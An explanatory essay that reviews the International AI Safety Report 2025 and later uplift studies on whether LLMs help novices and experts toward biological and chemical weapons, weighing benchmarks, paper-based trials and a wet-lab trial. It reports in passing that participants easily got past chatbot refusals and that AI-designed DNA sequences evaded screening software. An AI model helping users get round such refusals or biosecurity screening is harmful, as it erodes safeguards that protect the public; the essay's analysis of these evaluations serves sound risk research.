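# The International AI Safety Report 2025 on whether AI helps people make biological and chemical weapons

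## What the January 2025 report concluded

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, surveys the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can carry out many kinds of task. The best-known examples are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They are built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can answer questions and write instructions. Biological and chemical attacks have so far required training, materials and practical skill that few people have, and one section of the report examined whether AI was changing that. It concluded that AI was lowering some of the barriers, but that the real-world effect was unclear.

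The report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 nations agreed to build a shared account of the evidence. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work and published it on 29 January 2025, before the Paris summit in February. Ninety-six experts contributed, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. On its web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the UK government says that neither governments nor industry influenced the content, though companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed drafts. The experts finished writing on 5 December 2024 and recommended no policies.

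### The terms

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had, usually the internet. Researchers measure it in uplift studies. The second edition of the survey, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), describes these as comparisons between people who have an AI system and a baseline, such as people who have only internet access. Marginal risk is the risk that a new tool adds to what existing technology already allows. A student who writes a much better plan with a chatbot than with a search engine has had uplift, but the marginal risk is close to zero if the student could never carry out either plan.

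In the 2025 survey, a novice is typically someone with a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant subject, and an expert is someone with a PhD or more. Novices therefore include both biology graduates and people who have never seen a laboratory. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and that is hard to pass on in writing, such as a sense of why an experiment has failed. Much of the later argument depends on whether an LLM can supply it.

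The International AI Safety Report 2025 also uses "general-purpose AI" to cover more than chatbots. It includes broadly capable models trained on scientific data, such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules and how they interact. The report acknowledges that AI researchers and biologists disagree about which models should count. The definition matters here because chatbots and protein models help different people with different work.

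### The stages of making a weapon

The International AI Safety Report 2025 bases its analysis on the usual stages of developing a chemical or biological product, because medicines and weapons are developed in much the same way. The stages are planning, acquisition, design, building and testing, mass production and formulation, and release.

The report concluded that LLMs had advanced most in planning. Information about such weapons has long been available because much of it also serves peaceful science, and LLMs help by gathering and organizing it. The strongest evidence came from OpenAI's tests of o1, which it released in September 2024. Evaluators rated o1's plans above those of PhD-level experts in most comparisons. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats, and raised its assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium", but it did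 not test whether o1 was useful to novices. These results come from OpenAI's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model and the safeguards it applied. The report marks every reference of this kind with an asterisk to warn readers that a company with a commercial interest produced it.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 found that AI can in some instances help people get around the controls on dangerous materials. This matters because those controls have been a main line of defence. But the finding is about information, and someone who knows of a way around the controls may still fail to obtain the materials.

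The AI tools used for design are mostly scientific models. AlphaProteo, from Google DeepMind, can design proteins that attach to their targets up to 300 times more strongly than existing alternatives, which could make medicines work at lower doses. The report warned that the same precision could be used to make more potent toxins. Many design tools were too complex for novices. Developers had begun to add chat interfaces that accept plain-language requests, but people still needed technical knowledge to use them well. The main concern at this stage was therefore that experts might make something worse than already exists, or make it with less effort.

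For building and testing, LLMs could write laboratory instructions and find mistakes in them. But they often left out critical safety information, such as when to wear protective equipment, so people who followed their advice could be injured. Automated laboratories were shortening the cycle of designing, building, testing and revising. One completed 20 rounds of improvement in two months, which would have taken six to twelve months by hand. If robots could reproduce the fine motor skills that novices take years to learn, people without those skills could do advanced work. Nobody had tested this systematically for the skills that biological weapons require, and machine failures still prevented full automation.

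The report described the last stages, turning a small sample into a quantity that can be stored and released, as "technically complex". AI applications were lowering some barriers here too, for example by improving the yield and stability of proteins. But state weapons programmes had failed at mass production, stabilisation and effective dispersal, and comparable problems had caused medicines to fail late in development. Growing whole organisms in quantity remained difficult, with or without AI. A recent LLM did well on simulated production and delivery tasks, but without details of the tests, the report could not determine how closely the simulations matched the practical problem.

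Some invented numbers help show why people read these findings so differently. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of producing a sound plan and then a 1% chance of completing the remaining steps, which makes the overall chance of success 0.5%. If AI raises the first figure to 90% and doesn't change the second, the overall chance rises to 0.9%, which is nearly double but still less than one in a hundred. How much that increase matters depends on how many people try and how bad one success would be.

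### Three wordings, and the trouble with novices

The report states its conclusion in the executive summary, in a "key information" box at the start of the relevant section, and in the body text. The wording differs across the three, most of all on novices.

The executive summary is the most guarded part of the report. Bengio and the other writers say that recent systems have "some ability" to give instructions and troubleshooting guidance for known weapons, and that they can help design new toxic compounds. They report that an AI system "sometimes performed better" at planning than experts with internet access, but add that real attempts still require substantial further resources and expertise. Their paragraph on these weapons does not mention novices.

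The box states the findings more strongly. It opens with "growing evidence" that AI is lowering some barriers "for both novices and experts", and it says the plans "surpass" those of PhD-level experts, where the earlier description said they sometimes did better. The same sentence adds that "their practical utility for novices remains uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because finding and combining information is a barrier, but a novice who overcomes it may still fail. A minister who reads only the first line of the box, however, will believe more firmly that AI lowers these barriers than one who reads the whole paragraph.

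The body of the report goes further, stating that tests show LLMs help novices pull the information together, "allowing them to develop plans faster than with the internet alone". The only source it cites for this measured uplift is Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, which does not support the claim. Soice and colleagues asked non-scientists on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in three groups of three to four, to spend an hour finding out whether chatbots would help someone cause a pandemic. The groups reported what they had found, and the researchers wrote the paper from those reports. No group was limited to the internet alone, participants could use search engines alongside the chatbots, and nobody measured speed. The researchers call their work "a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous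 set of pre-registered experiments". It is fair evidence that chatbots of 2023 would discuss the subject with people who had no training in it, and that some of their refusals were easy to overcome.

The writers correct the claim about novices in the same paragraph of the survey. Two sentences later, they note that a range of models had given no significant improvement over plans made with the internet alone. Near the end, they warn that a novice with a well-formulated plan might still be unable to carry it out. They also point out that OpenAI had left novices out of its o1 assessment. Of the three wordings, the box's "uncertain" fits this evidence best. For experts, the statement that AI improves written plans had direct support, though only from one company's tests of its own product.

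The International AI Safety Report 2025 offers less evidence on chemical weapons than the section's title suggests. It mentions plans for "chemical and biological weapons", but the comparisons with the internet that it cites concern biological attacks, as does OpenAI's change of rating. The chemical evidence is mainly about design tools. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still found that evaluators had given chemical risks less attention than biological ones.

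### What had changed since May 2024

75 experts had published an interim version eight months earlier, with a different tone. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) stated that general-purpose AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat", but that future threats were hard to assess or rule out. The few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI helped malicious actors obtain pathogens better than the internet did. The experts did not assess chemical risks, for lack of scientific work on them. They also raised a doubt about method that has persisted in the later debate, as they were unsure whether statistical significance is a good measure of a model's risk and found it hard to say how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

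The interim report of May 2024 found "no clear current threat", but the January 2025 report found "growing evidence" of lower barriers. Between the two, OpenAI had released o1 and raised its own risk rating. AlphaFold 3 had improved on earlier predictions of how molecules interact, and another model, ESM3, could work with the sequence, structure and function of a protein at once. Industry and biosecurity groups had begun to draw up common practice for testing. The interim report had observed that no existing study evaluated whether AI gives malicious actors uplift in practical laboratory work, and the January 2025 report could still cite none. The change in tone therefore came from improvements in models and in written plans, without new evidence on whether anyone could carry out those plans.

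After the survey was written but before it was published, OpenAI shared early results from a new model, o3, which did markedly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a Chair's note to the front of the survey, and a footnote in the box on biological and chemical attacks refers readers to it. He wrote that earlier gains in science and programming had brought more evidence of risks such as biological attacks, so readers should take the survey's risk assessments knowing that AI had since become more capable. For o3 itself, he wrote, there was "no information to confirm nor rule out major novel and/or immediate risks". The note contains no new finding about weapons, but it makes clear that the survey's conclusions describe models only up to o1.

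Later editions changed the wording on novices again. In October 2025 the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) stated that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", on evidence that was still "limited and contested". In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that several developers could not exclude the possibility that their newest models would help novices, and described the evidence of real-world uplift as mixed. "Cannot exclude" may describe the same state of knowledge as "uncertain", but it shifts the burden of proof from those who see a danger to the company that wants to release the model.

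### The gaps the writers admitted

Key evidence about malicious actors and the technical steps that delay them is confidential, as are some safety assessments of AI models, which limits what people outside government can know. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a paper that identified the most important obstacle would also help attackers focus on overcoming it. But it means the public record could understate or overstate how much AI helps. Classified work might reveal an alarming degree of help, or a bottleneck that chatbots do nothing to remove.

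Law and prudence limit testing. Researchers may not make a biological weapon to see whether AI helps, and countries that belong to the treaties against biological and chemical weapons must prevent others from making them. Bengio and colleagues explain that researchers usually test a harmless substitute task, such as growing low-risk bacteria or making a pharmaceutical. Researchers then have to judge how well the result applies to a weapon.

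Even where tests are lawful, the International AI Safety Report 2025 found them hard to compare. Novices are members of the public in one study and people with a degree in the subject in another. Experts have a PhD in one study and decades of experience in another. Some studies do not define either term. A result that "novices" improved could therefore describe a few thousand people or most of the adult population, and a government would want to know which. Marginal risk was also difficult to estimate because there were few standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score models. Testing the design tools properly means making the molecule and seeing whether it works, which is slow and expensive. Most evaluators looked at one tool or one capability by itself, although the risk depends on the whole chain of stages.

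The most important gap in the evidence was that nobody had published an evaluation of how well novices perform laboratory work under an LLM's instruction. The International AI Safety Report 2025 acknowledged that this left the credibility of the risk open to "substantial debate".

That debate has produced three main views. Some experts hold that AI already makes these weapons somewhat easier to develop than the internet alone does. Others reply that written advice is not enough, because a novice still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. A third view is that developers should strengthen their safeguards before the question is settled. This is one response to what the International AI Safety Report 2025 calls the "evidence dilemma": early measures may turn out to be unnecessary, but proof may come too late to be useful.

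## The case that AI already lowers the barriers

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a sceptical review, cites estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials needed to carry out a biological attack. Their skills depend partly on knowledge that takes years to acquire. People who think AI already lowers the barriers argue that a chatbot can now supply much of that knowledge on request. Because the group is so small, even modest help could matter, since another 30,000 people would double it.

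Lack of knowledge may have stopped attackers before. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. One hypothesis is that its lead scientist, who had a PhD in virology, had misunderstood a basic fact about the organism he was working with. A search engine might not have helped him, because he would have had to know what to ask. An LLM can point out something the user has overlooked. Sandbrink leaves open whether the LLMs of 2023 taught such subjects better than a search engine.

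### OpenAI's tests of o1

According to the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, evaluators preferred o1's plans to those of PhD-level experts 72% of the time. They preferred its laboratory instructions to PhD-written ones 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4. The model's accuracy in finding errors in laboratory plans rose from 57% to 73%.

If evaluators had no preference between the model and the experts, they would choose each 50% of the time. On laboratory instructions, they chose GPT-4 close to 50% of the time and o1 80% of the time. The survey describes the evaluators only as experts and doesn't give the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, sampling error alone would leave the true rate for the plans between about 60% and 84%. With 500, the range would be about 68% to 76%. A preference for a plan is also weaker evidence than the plan's success, since an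 evaluator can prefer the clearer of two plans that would both fail.

OpenAI gave the earlier rating of "low" to GPT-4o in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). After testing, it gave o1-preview, the first version of o1 it released, a rating of "medium". Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could not deploy a model above the "high" threshold until safeguards had brought the rating down to "medium", so the new rating did not prevent a release.

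A blog post from the following month, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, describes what led to the change. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) OpenAI had found o1-preview significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack. The post argues that a layperson would need more help than an expert, and probably some coaching through the laboratory work. OpenAI had not tested o1 with laypeople.

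### Why the classroom exercise could not measure uplift

In their 2023 classroom exercise, Soice and colleagues gave chatbots to people without training, but had no control group without chatbots. Even if all three of their groups found the information they wanted, similar groups with a search engine might have found it too, in which case the chatbots provided no uplift, or none of them might have, in which case the chatbots made all the difference. The exercise can't distinguish between these cases without a control group.

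Peppin and colleagues make this criticism. The students had also already heard experts discuss biological risk, so some of what they achieved may have come from the teaching. Soice and colleagues themselves concluded that chatbots could not yet take non-experts through the process of reliably causing a pandemic.

Earlier work had not compared AI with the internet alone, but two studies soon did. RAND, a research institute, ran one with 45 participants, and OpenAI ran one with 100. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Both came out before OpenAI's o1 model, so the case that AI lowers the barriers now depends on showing that models have improved since then and that novices can benefit from the improvement.

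### Models against experts

The improvement in models is the easier of the two to establish. In 2025, Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models solve practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists developed and reviewed its 279 questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, 172 of the questions require images.

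The questions are difficult even for specialists. Each offers 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model has to pick out all the true ones. A random guess would be right one time in 16 on the shortest questions and about one time in 1,000 on the longest. Experts scored about 22%, although they could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues. The best model in the original study outperformed 94% of the virologists, even in their own specialities (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The result bears directly on whether an LLM can supply tacit knowledge.

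In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose researchers helped write the virology test, examined pre-release versions of a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the biological content filters switched off. The model exceeded all the expert scores on fixed sets of questions. It also did well on tasks it had to carry out itself, but those results were less conclusive.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a similar pattern in models released up to October 2025. The institute, a government body, wrote its own open-ended questions and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology. The best models scored up to 60% higher than that, which implies a score of about 61%. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the most advanced systems scored almost 90% higher than experts, who scored 44%.

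A beginner may not know how to describe a problem in words, so the institute also tested whether models could give advice from images, such as pictures of a contaminated dish or an instrument reading. For a long time, their answers were far worse than what a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could offer. In mid-2025, models outperformed experts on these questions for the first time. However, the institute found that they still struggled to complete a common genetic-engineering design task from start to finish, for example because they put the parts in the wrong order.

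### What novices gain

An expert-level answer helps novices only if they can obtain it, recognise that it is right and use it. The UK AI Security Institute tested part of this by asking non-experts to write instructions for a virology laboratory procedure. People who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

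Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and they can make an effect sound larger than it is. Suppose 20% of the internet group succeeded. Their odds would be 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, and 4.7 times those odds corresponds to a success rate of 54%. If only 2% of the internet group succeeded, the same ratio would mean a rate of about 9%. The institute's result is strong evidence of uplift on a written task, but we can't tell from the ratio alone how many novices could do it.

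The same distinction affects the main result of a February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology tasks on a computer, some with several LLMs and some with only the internet. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task. The paper reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate, and that their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%.

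These figures do not fit together as a ratio of accuracy. Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4, and an accuracy 4.16 times as high as 5% would be almost 21%. They fit much better as a ratio of odds:

(0.17 ÷ 0.83) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 3.9

Rounding can explain the remaining gap, because an accuracy of 18% would give an odds ratio of 4.17. Zhang and colleagues also label the interval around their estimate, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio interval. Accuracy with AI was therefore about three and a half times as high as without it, a gain of about 12 percentage points. That is still a large effect, though most answers were wrong even with AI.

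With LLMs, the novices outscored experts on some tests. Their score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 5.1% with the internet to 27.7% with LLMs, compared with 22.2% for experts. On a similar test about human pathogens, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. Experts scored higher on a test of molecular biology, with 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. This weakens the claim that AI made the novices better than experts, but it can't explain their gain over the internet, since they had the same time limit with and without LLMs.

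The sample is another reason for caution. Only ten people, none with a background in science or engineering, answered the written questions. They alternated between working with and without LLMs, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and mostly did one coding task each. Some participants had experience testing language models, so their results are a poor guide to what an ordinary member of the public would achieve.

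LLMs gave no measurable benefit on the longest task, a problem in virology. Novices with LLMs scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. If so, LLMs may have helped on other tasks partly by leading novices to the right source. But their analysis of participants' written responses suggests that correcting major mistakes was more important.

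The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices using LLMs. One reading is that access to an expert system does not make its user an expert. A more worrying reading is that people who learn to use the models well, or who trust them more, could get much more out of them than these participants did.

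Zhang and colleagues also state that 89.6% of participants with LLMs had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is a loose measure, because it counts everyone whose responses gave no indication of difficulty, including people who may never have mentioned the subject. Roughly a quarter of the participants with LLMs met a refusal at some point.

Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that LLMs give novices no more help than the internet does. Both measured only written or on-screen work, and Zhang and colleagues call the effect in physical laboratories "an urgent open question".

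### Biological design tools

Scientific AI models are mainly useful to people who already have some training. Bengio's survey reports that AI's accuracy in predicting how proteins bind to small molecules, which include both medicines and chemical weapons, rose from 42% to 90% during 2024. A tool called EVEscape predicted 66% of the coronavirus variants that later became dominant, compared with 17% for earlier models. Such predictions could help vaccine developers prepare for future variants, but could also help an attacker look for changes that would defeat existing immunity.

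Peppin and colleagues doubt that predictions of this kind carry over easily to the laboratory. They cite several studies in which AlphaFold's predicted structures were less useful for drug design than experimentally measured ones, partly because the model could not account for conditions such as temperature and acidity. Those studies concern an earlier version of AlphaFold, so they do not settle how useful the newer tools are.

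AI design tools can also weaken defences. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether orders resemble known biological hazards. A 2024 study cited in Bengio's survey found that some screening software missed a large proportion of sequences that AI tools had designed to function like those hazards while looking different. The researchers also found a fix that let updated software detect around 97% of the designs, but it helps only where companies install it. The missed sequences are an example of AI weakening a barrier, though a computer test of screening software does not show that the designs would work.

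### Chemical weapons

The evidence on chemical weapons is much thinner. In the best-known study, published in 2022, Urbina and colleagues changed the settings of a commercial AI model for drug discovery so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. The experiment showed how easily someone could repurpose a beneficial tool. It did not test whether AI would help anyone make the molecules, and a list of candidates is of little use without the ability to make them.

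The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, set up a 15-member working group on AI in 2025. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group concluded that AI tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It was concerned that people with little formal training in chemistry could use publicly available tools to search large numbers of molecules, and that some services that plan how to make a chemical may not check who their users are.

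The working group also considered what would happen if people combined these tools with automated laboratories that accept instructions over the internet. In principle, a customer could then have a complex molecule made without handling the ingredients or the equipment. Inspectors who watch for suspicious purchases would see only part of the activity. But such laboratories remain most common in advanced research, and the group mostly describes misuse as something that "could" or "may" happen. The group drew on published research and 26 presentations, and its main example of misuse in design was the 2022 study.

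Other recent work tests models' knowledge. Experts scored 48% on the UK AI Security Institute's set of more than 280 chemistry questions, and models took longer to overtake experts there than in biology. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter article, lists several public benchmarks that cover chemistry, including ChemBench and ChemSafetyBench. They test a model's knowledge of hazardous chemistry, its ability to reason about it, or whether it refuses to discuss it. None of these tests measures how much better a person performs with a model's help, and the two uplift results for novices described above both come from biology.

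One reason for the imbalance is that risk assessments often concentrate on the events that could kill the most people, such as pandemics, as Bengio's survey points out. That may be a sensible way to use limited resources, but it means that evidence about biological weapons is used to judge chemical risks too. The two kinds of weapon require different materials and supply chains, so a novice's success with a virology question is weak evidence of whether the same person could make a chemical weapon.

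## The case that written advice is not enough

Sceptics accept that LLMs can help novices with written work, but argue that weapons programmes have usually failed at a later stage. This argument predates chatbots and comes from scholars who asked why governments with money, trained scientists and the whole published literature had so much trouble making biological weapons.

### What past weapons programmes lacked

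Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, compared the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Aum Shinrikyo cult. She found the work slow, difficult and expensive, with results that rarely matched the investment. The International AI Safety Report 2025 cites her book, which is the main historical support for the view that instructions are not enough.

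Part of her explanation is tacit knowledge. According to Eden, Egert and colleagues in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), a scholarly discussion of the book, she distinguishes two kinds. People could put the first kind into words, but in practice they learn it by working beside someone who has it. The second kind cannot be put into words and takes long collaboration to pass on. Laboratories also change standard procedures to suit their own conditions and rarely write the changes down. One controversial virology experiment took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but the published article was eight pages long.

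The other part is organisation. The American and Soviet programmes suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work from one site or team to another, even though they could move the documents too. Aum Shinrikyo had the same trouble on a smaller scale when it left Tokyo for Mount Fuji. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and rigid planning led staff to follow "correct" procedures and even to fake results. A chatbot gives a novice more information, which these programmes already had plenty of, but the novice still has no colleagues and no practice.

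The historical evidence is inconclusive, though. The Soviet Union eventually produced hundreds of tons of one agent, so enough people and money can overcome these barriers. It is also unclear why Aum failed. A chatbot might have corrected the lead scientist's suspected misunderstanding, but it would have helped much less if the group failed because it lost practical knowledge in the move.

Revill and Jefferson, whose 2014 article the International AI Safety Report 2025 also cites, argue that discussions of biological weapons often neglect tacit knowledge, but also that information technology has partly eroded it. For example, a video can show a movement that a written protocol only names. An LLM might further erode the kind of tacit knowledge that people can put into words, since some of them have already done so. It is harder to see how text could convey the kind that people can't readily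 put into words.

### The two trials of 2024

The first attempts to measure what LLMs add to the internet involved no laboratory work. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which teams of three researchers played attackers. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had an LLM, making 12 main teams. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

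Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root, so that a strong score in one area could not make up for a very weak score in the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave it a combined score of 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

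Teams with an LLM averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If LLMs made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. RAND's test statistic implies a 95% interval for the effect of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. That is consistent with LLMs helping modestly, but not with their turning these poor plans into satisfactory ones, which would have required a score of at least 7.

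The models' refusals also make the RAND exercise harder to interpret. One of the two LLMs declined so many detailed questions that its teams went back to Google, so the exercise partly measured safeguards. The teams also varied a great deal. RAND added three teams outside the main comparison, and one of these, whose members were skilled at getting round refusals, scored highest of all 15. But Mouton and colleagues traced its success to careful reading of scientific papers, and the judges did not discuss its plan, a step that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

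OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial with shorter tasks. The participants were 50 experts with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. They answered five research questions, one for each stage from the initial idea to release, and graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers out of 10.

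With GPT-4, experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness, while students scored 0.25 and 0.41 higher. None of these differences was statistically significant, and participants with the model were no faster. Only the experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so the trial cannot show whether their larger increases came from their expertise or from that version.

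A result that is not statistically significant is one that chance could plausibly have produced. The true effect may still not be zero, and a small study can easily miss a real one. When 25 people with AI are compared with 25 without it, a real effect must be about 0.8 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, which would put the average person with AI above 79% of the people without it. An effect half that size could matter a great deal and would usually go undetected. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects, and Walsh (2024), in a commentary on the two studies, warned against treating either as conclusive.

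RAND's study used models from the summer of 2023 and OpenAI's used GPT-4, and newer models have long since surpassed them. The sceptics' main point still holds, however, because neither study required participants to make anything.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Early wet-lab studies were very small. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) describes evaluations that Los Alamos National Laboratory began in July 2024, in which people asked GPT-4o for help with standard tasks such as keeping cells alive. A later Los Alamos pilot randomised ten employees with no laboratory experience. A study of that size can show whether a test is practical, but little else. If four out of five people succeeded with AI and one out of five without it, the difference could easily be due to chance.

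Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a much larger study between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, call it the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind. The study addressed the gap in laboratory evidence that the International AI Safety Report 2025 had identified.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, half of them from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These included o3, which METR (2026), reflecting on the trial, identifies as the model that had beaten most virologists at troubleshooting. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous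 requests, were off. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before learning which group they were in.

The work was a harmless stand-in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants first had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately. They then moved on to the core steps of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. A fifth task was to measure genetic material. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked over 39 four-hour sessions, or about four working weeks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

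Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no LLMs (6.6%). The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's rate, that interval corresponds to a success rate with LLMs of about 1.6% to 17%. The data are therefore compatible with LLMs cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it, but they count against a tripling.

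The interval is wide because so few people finished. Two more successes in the LLM group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them, a ratio of about 2.1, which the results do not rule out. They calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

The absolute numbers are more informative than the ratio. Four of the 77 people with LLMs succeeded. Whatever the true ratio, that result is very hard to reconcile with a 40% success rate, or with the 27% that a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted. These models did not enable the typical novice to do this work in eight weeks. That is some comfort to a government worried about typical novices, but it is less informative about the most capable few, because four people finished with LLMs and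 five finished without.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

Other measurements in the same trial favoured the LLM group. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with LLMs and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The LLM group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across the four main tasks, more people in the LLM group reached the step. These comparisons are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems.

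Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model to make better use of such results. They estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is about an 85% chance that LLMs helped. The interval includes a reduction of a quarter, and an effect above 2.6-fold is unlikely. (The interval's upper end matches the earlier one's by coincidence.) The estimate is for one typical task, not for finishing the whole sequence. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few had finished, it deserves less weight than the result of the analysis they had planned in advance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary, describes the overall pattern as a positive trend without a statistically significant advantage,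 which seems fair.

The participants' experience fits the tacit-knowledge argument quite well. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video shows what good technique and healthy cells look like. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping, even as people without them increasingly believed they were at a disadvantage. Those who used LLMs most did no better at cell culture than those who used them least. Two in five people with LLMs never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs.

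Cell culture fits the argument less well. The researchers had expected it to be hard because people traditionally learn sterile technique and what healthy cells look like from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a DNA task simpler than its real counterpart, and they did not have to obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in other ways, because the rules prohibited participants from taking longer than eight weeks, studying at home or asking other people for help, all of which a determined person could do.

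### Bad hands or bad advice?

The success rate may have been low because novices lacked the skill to carry out good advice, or because the advice was wrong. Hong and colleagues reported that models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND argued that these errors had mattered more than the original analysis suggested.

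Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the DNA task. Before starting laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable method of joining them. Both choices can be made at a computer, and an LLM ought to be good at them. Sixty people in the LLM group requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had requested several pieces that included the right ones. The researchers checked the laboratory notebooks for what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had used the wrong pieces and another four the wrong method, which left 29 with a plan that could have worked.

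Twelve people completed the task. The apparent success rate at the bench depends on which number they are divided by:

12 ÷ 56 ≈ 21%

12 ÷ 29 ≈ 41%

By the first figure, about four in five people who knew what to do could not do it. By the second, about three in five could not. Of the 60, 48 failed, and 31 of those had a plan that could not have succeeded however skilled they were. The other 17 failed despite having a workable plan, so practical skill remained a serious obstacle.

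Rodriguez and colleagues say that the bench success rate "could be as high as" 41%. They are right to hedge, because the 29 people were not a random sample. They had either obtained the right answer from a model or recognised it, and people who can do that may also be more careful in the laboratory. The original trial provides some evidence for this, since people in the internet group who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The estimate in the LLM group was similar but not statistically significant. If the 31 people with unworkable plans had received correct ones and matched the 41% rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. At half that rate, there would have been about 18.

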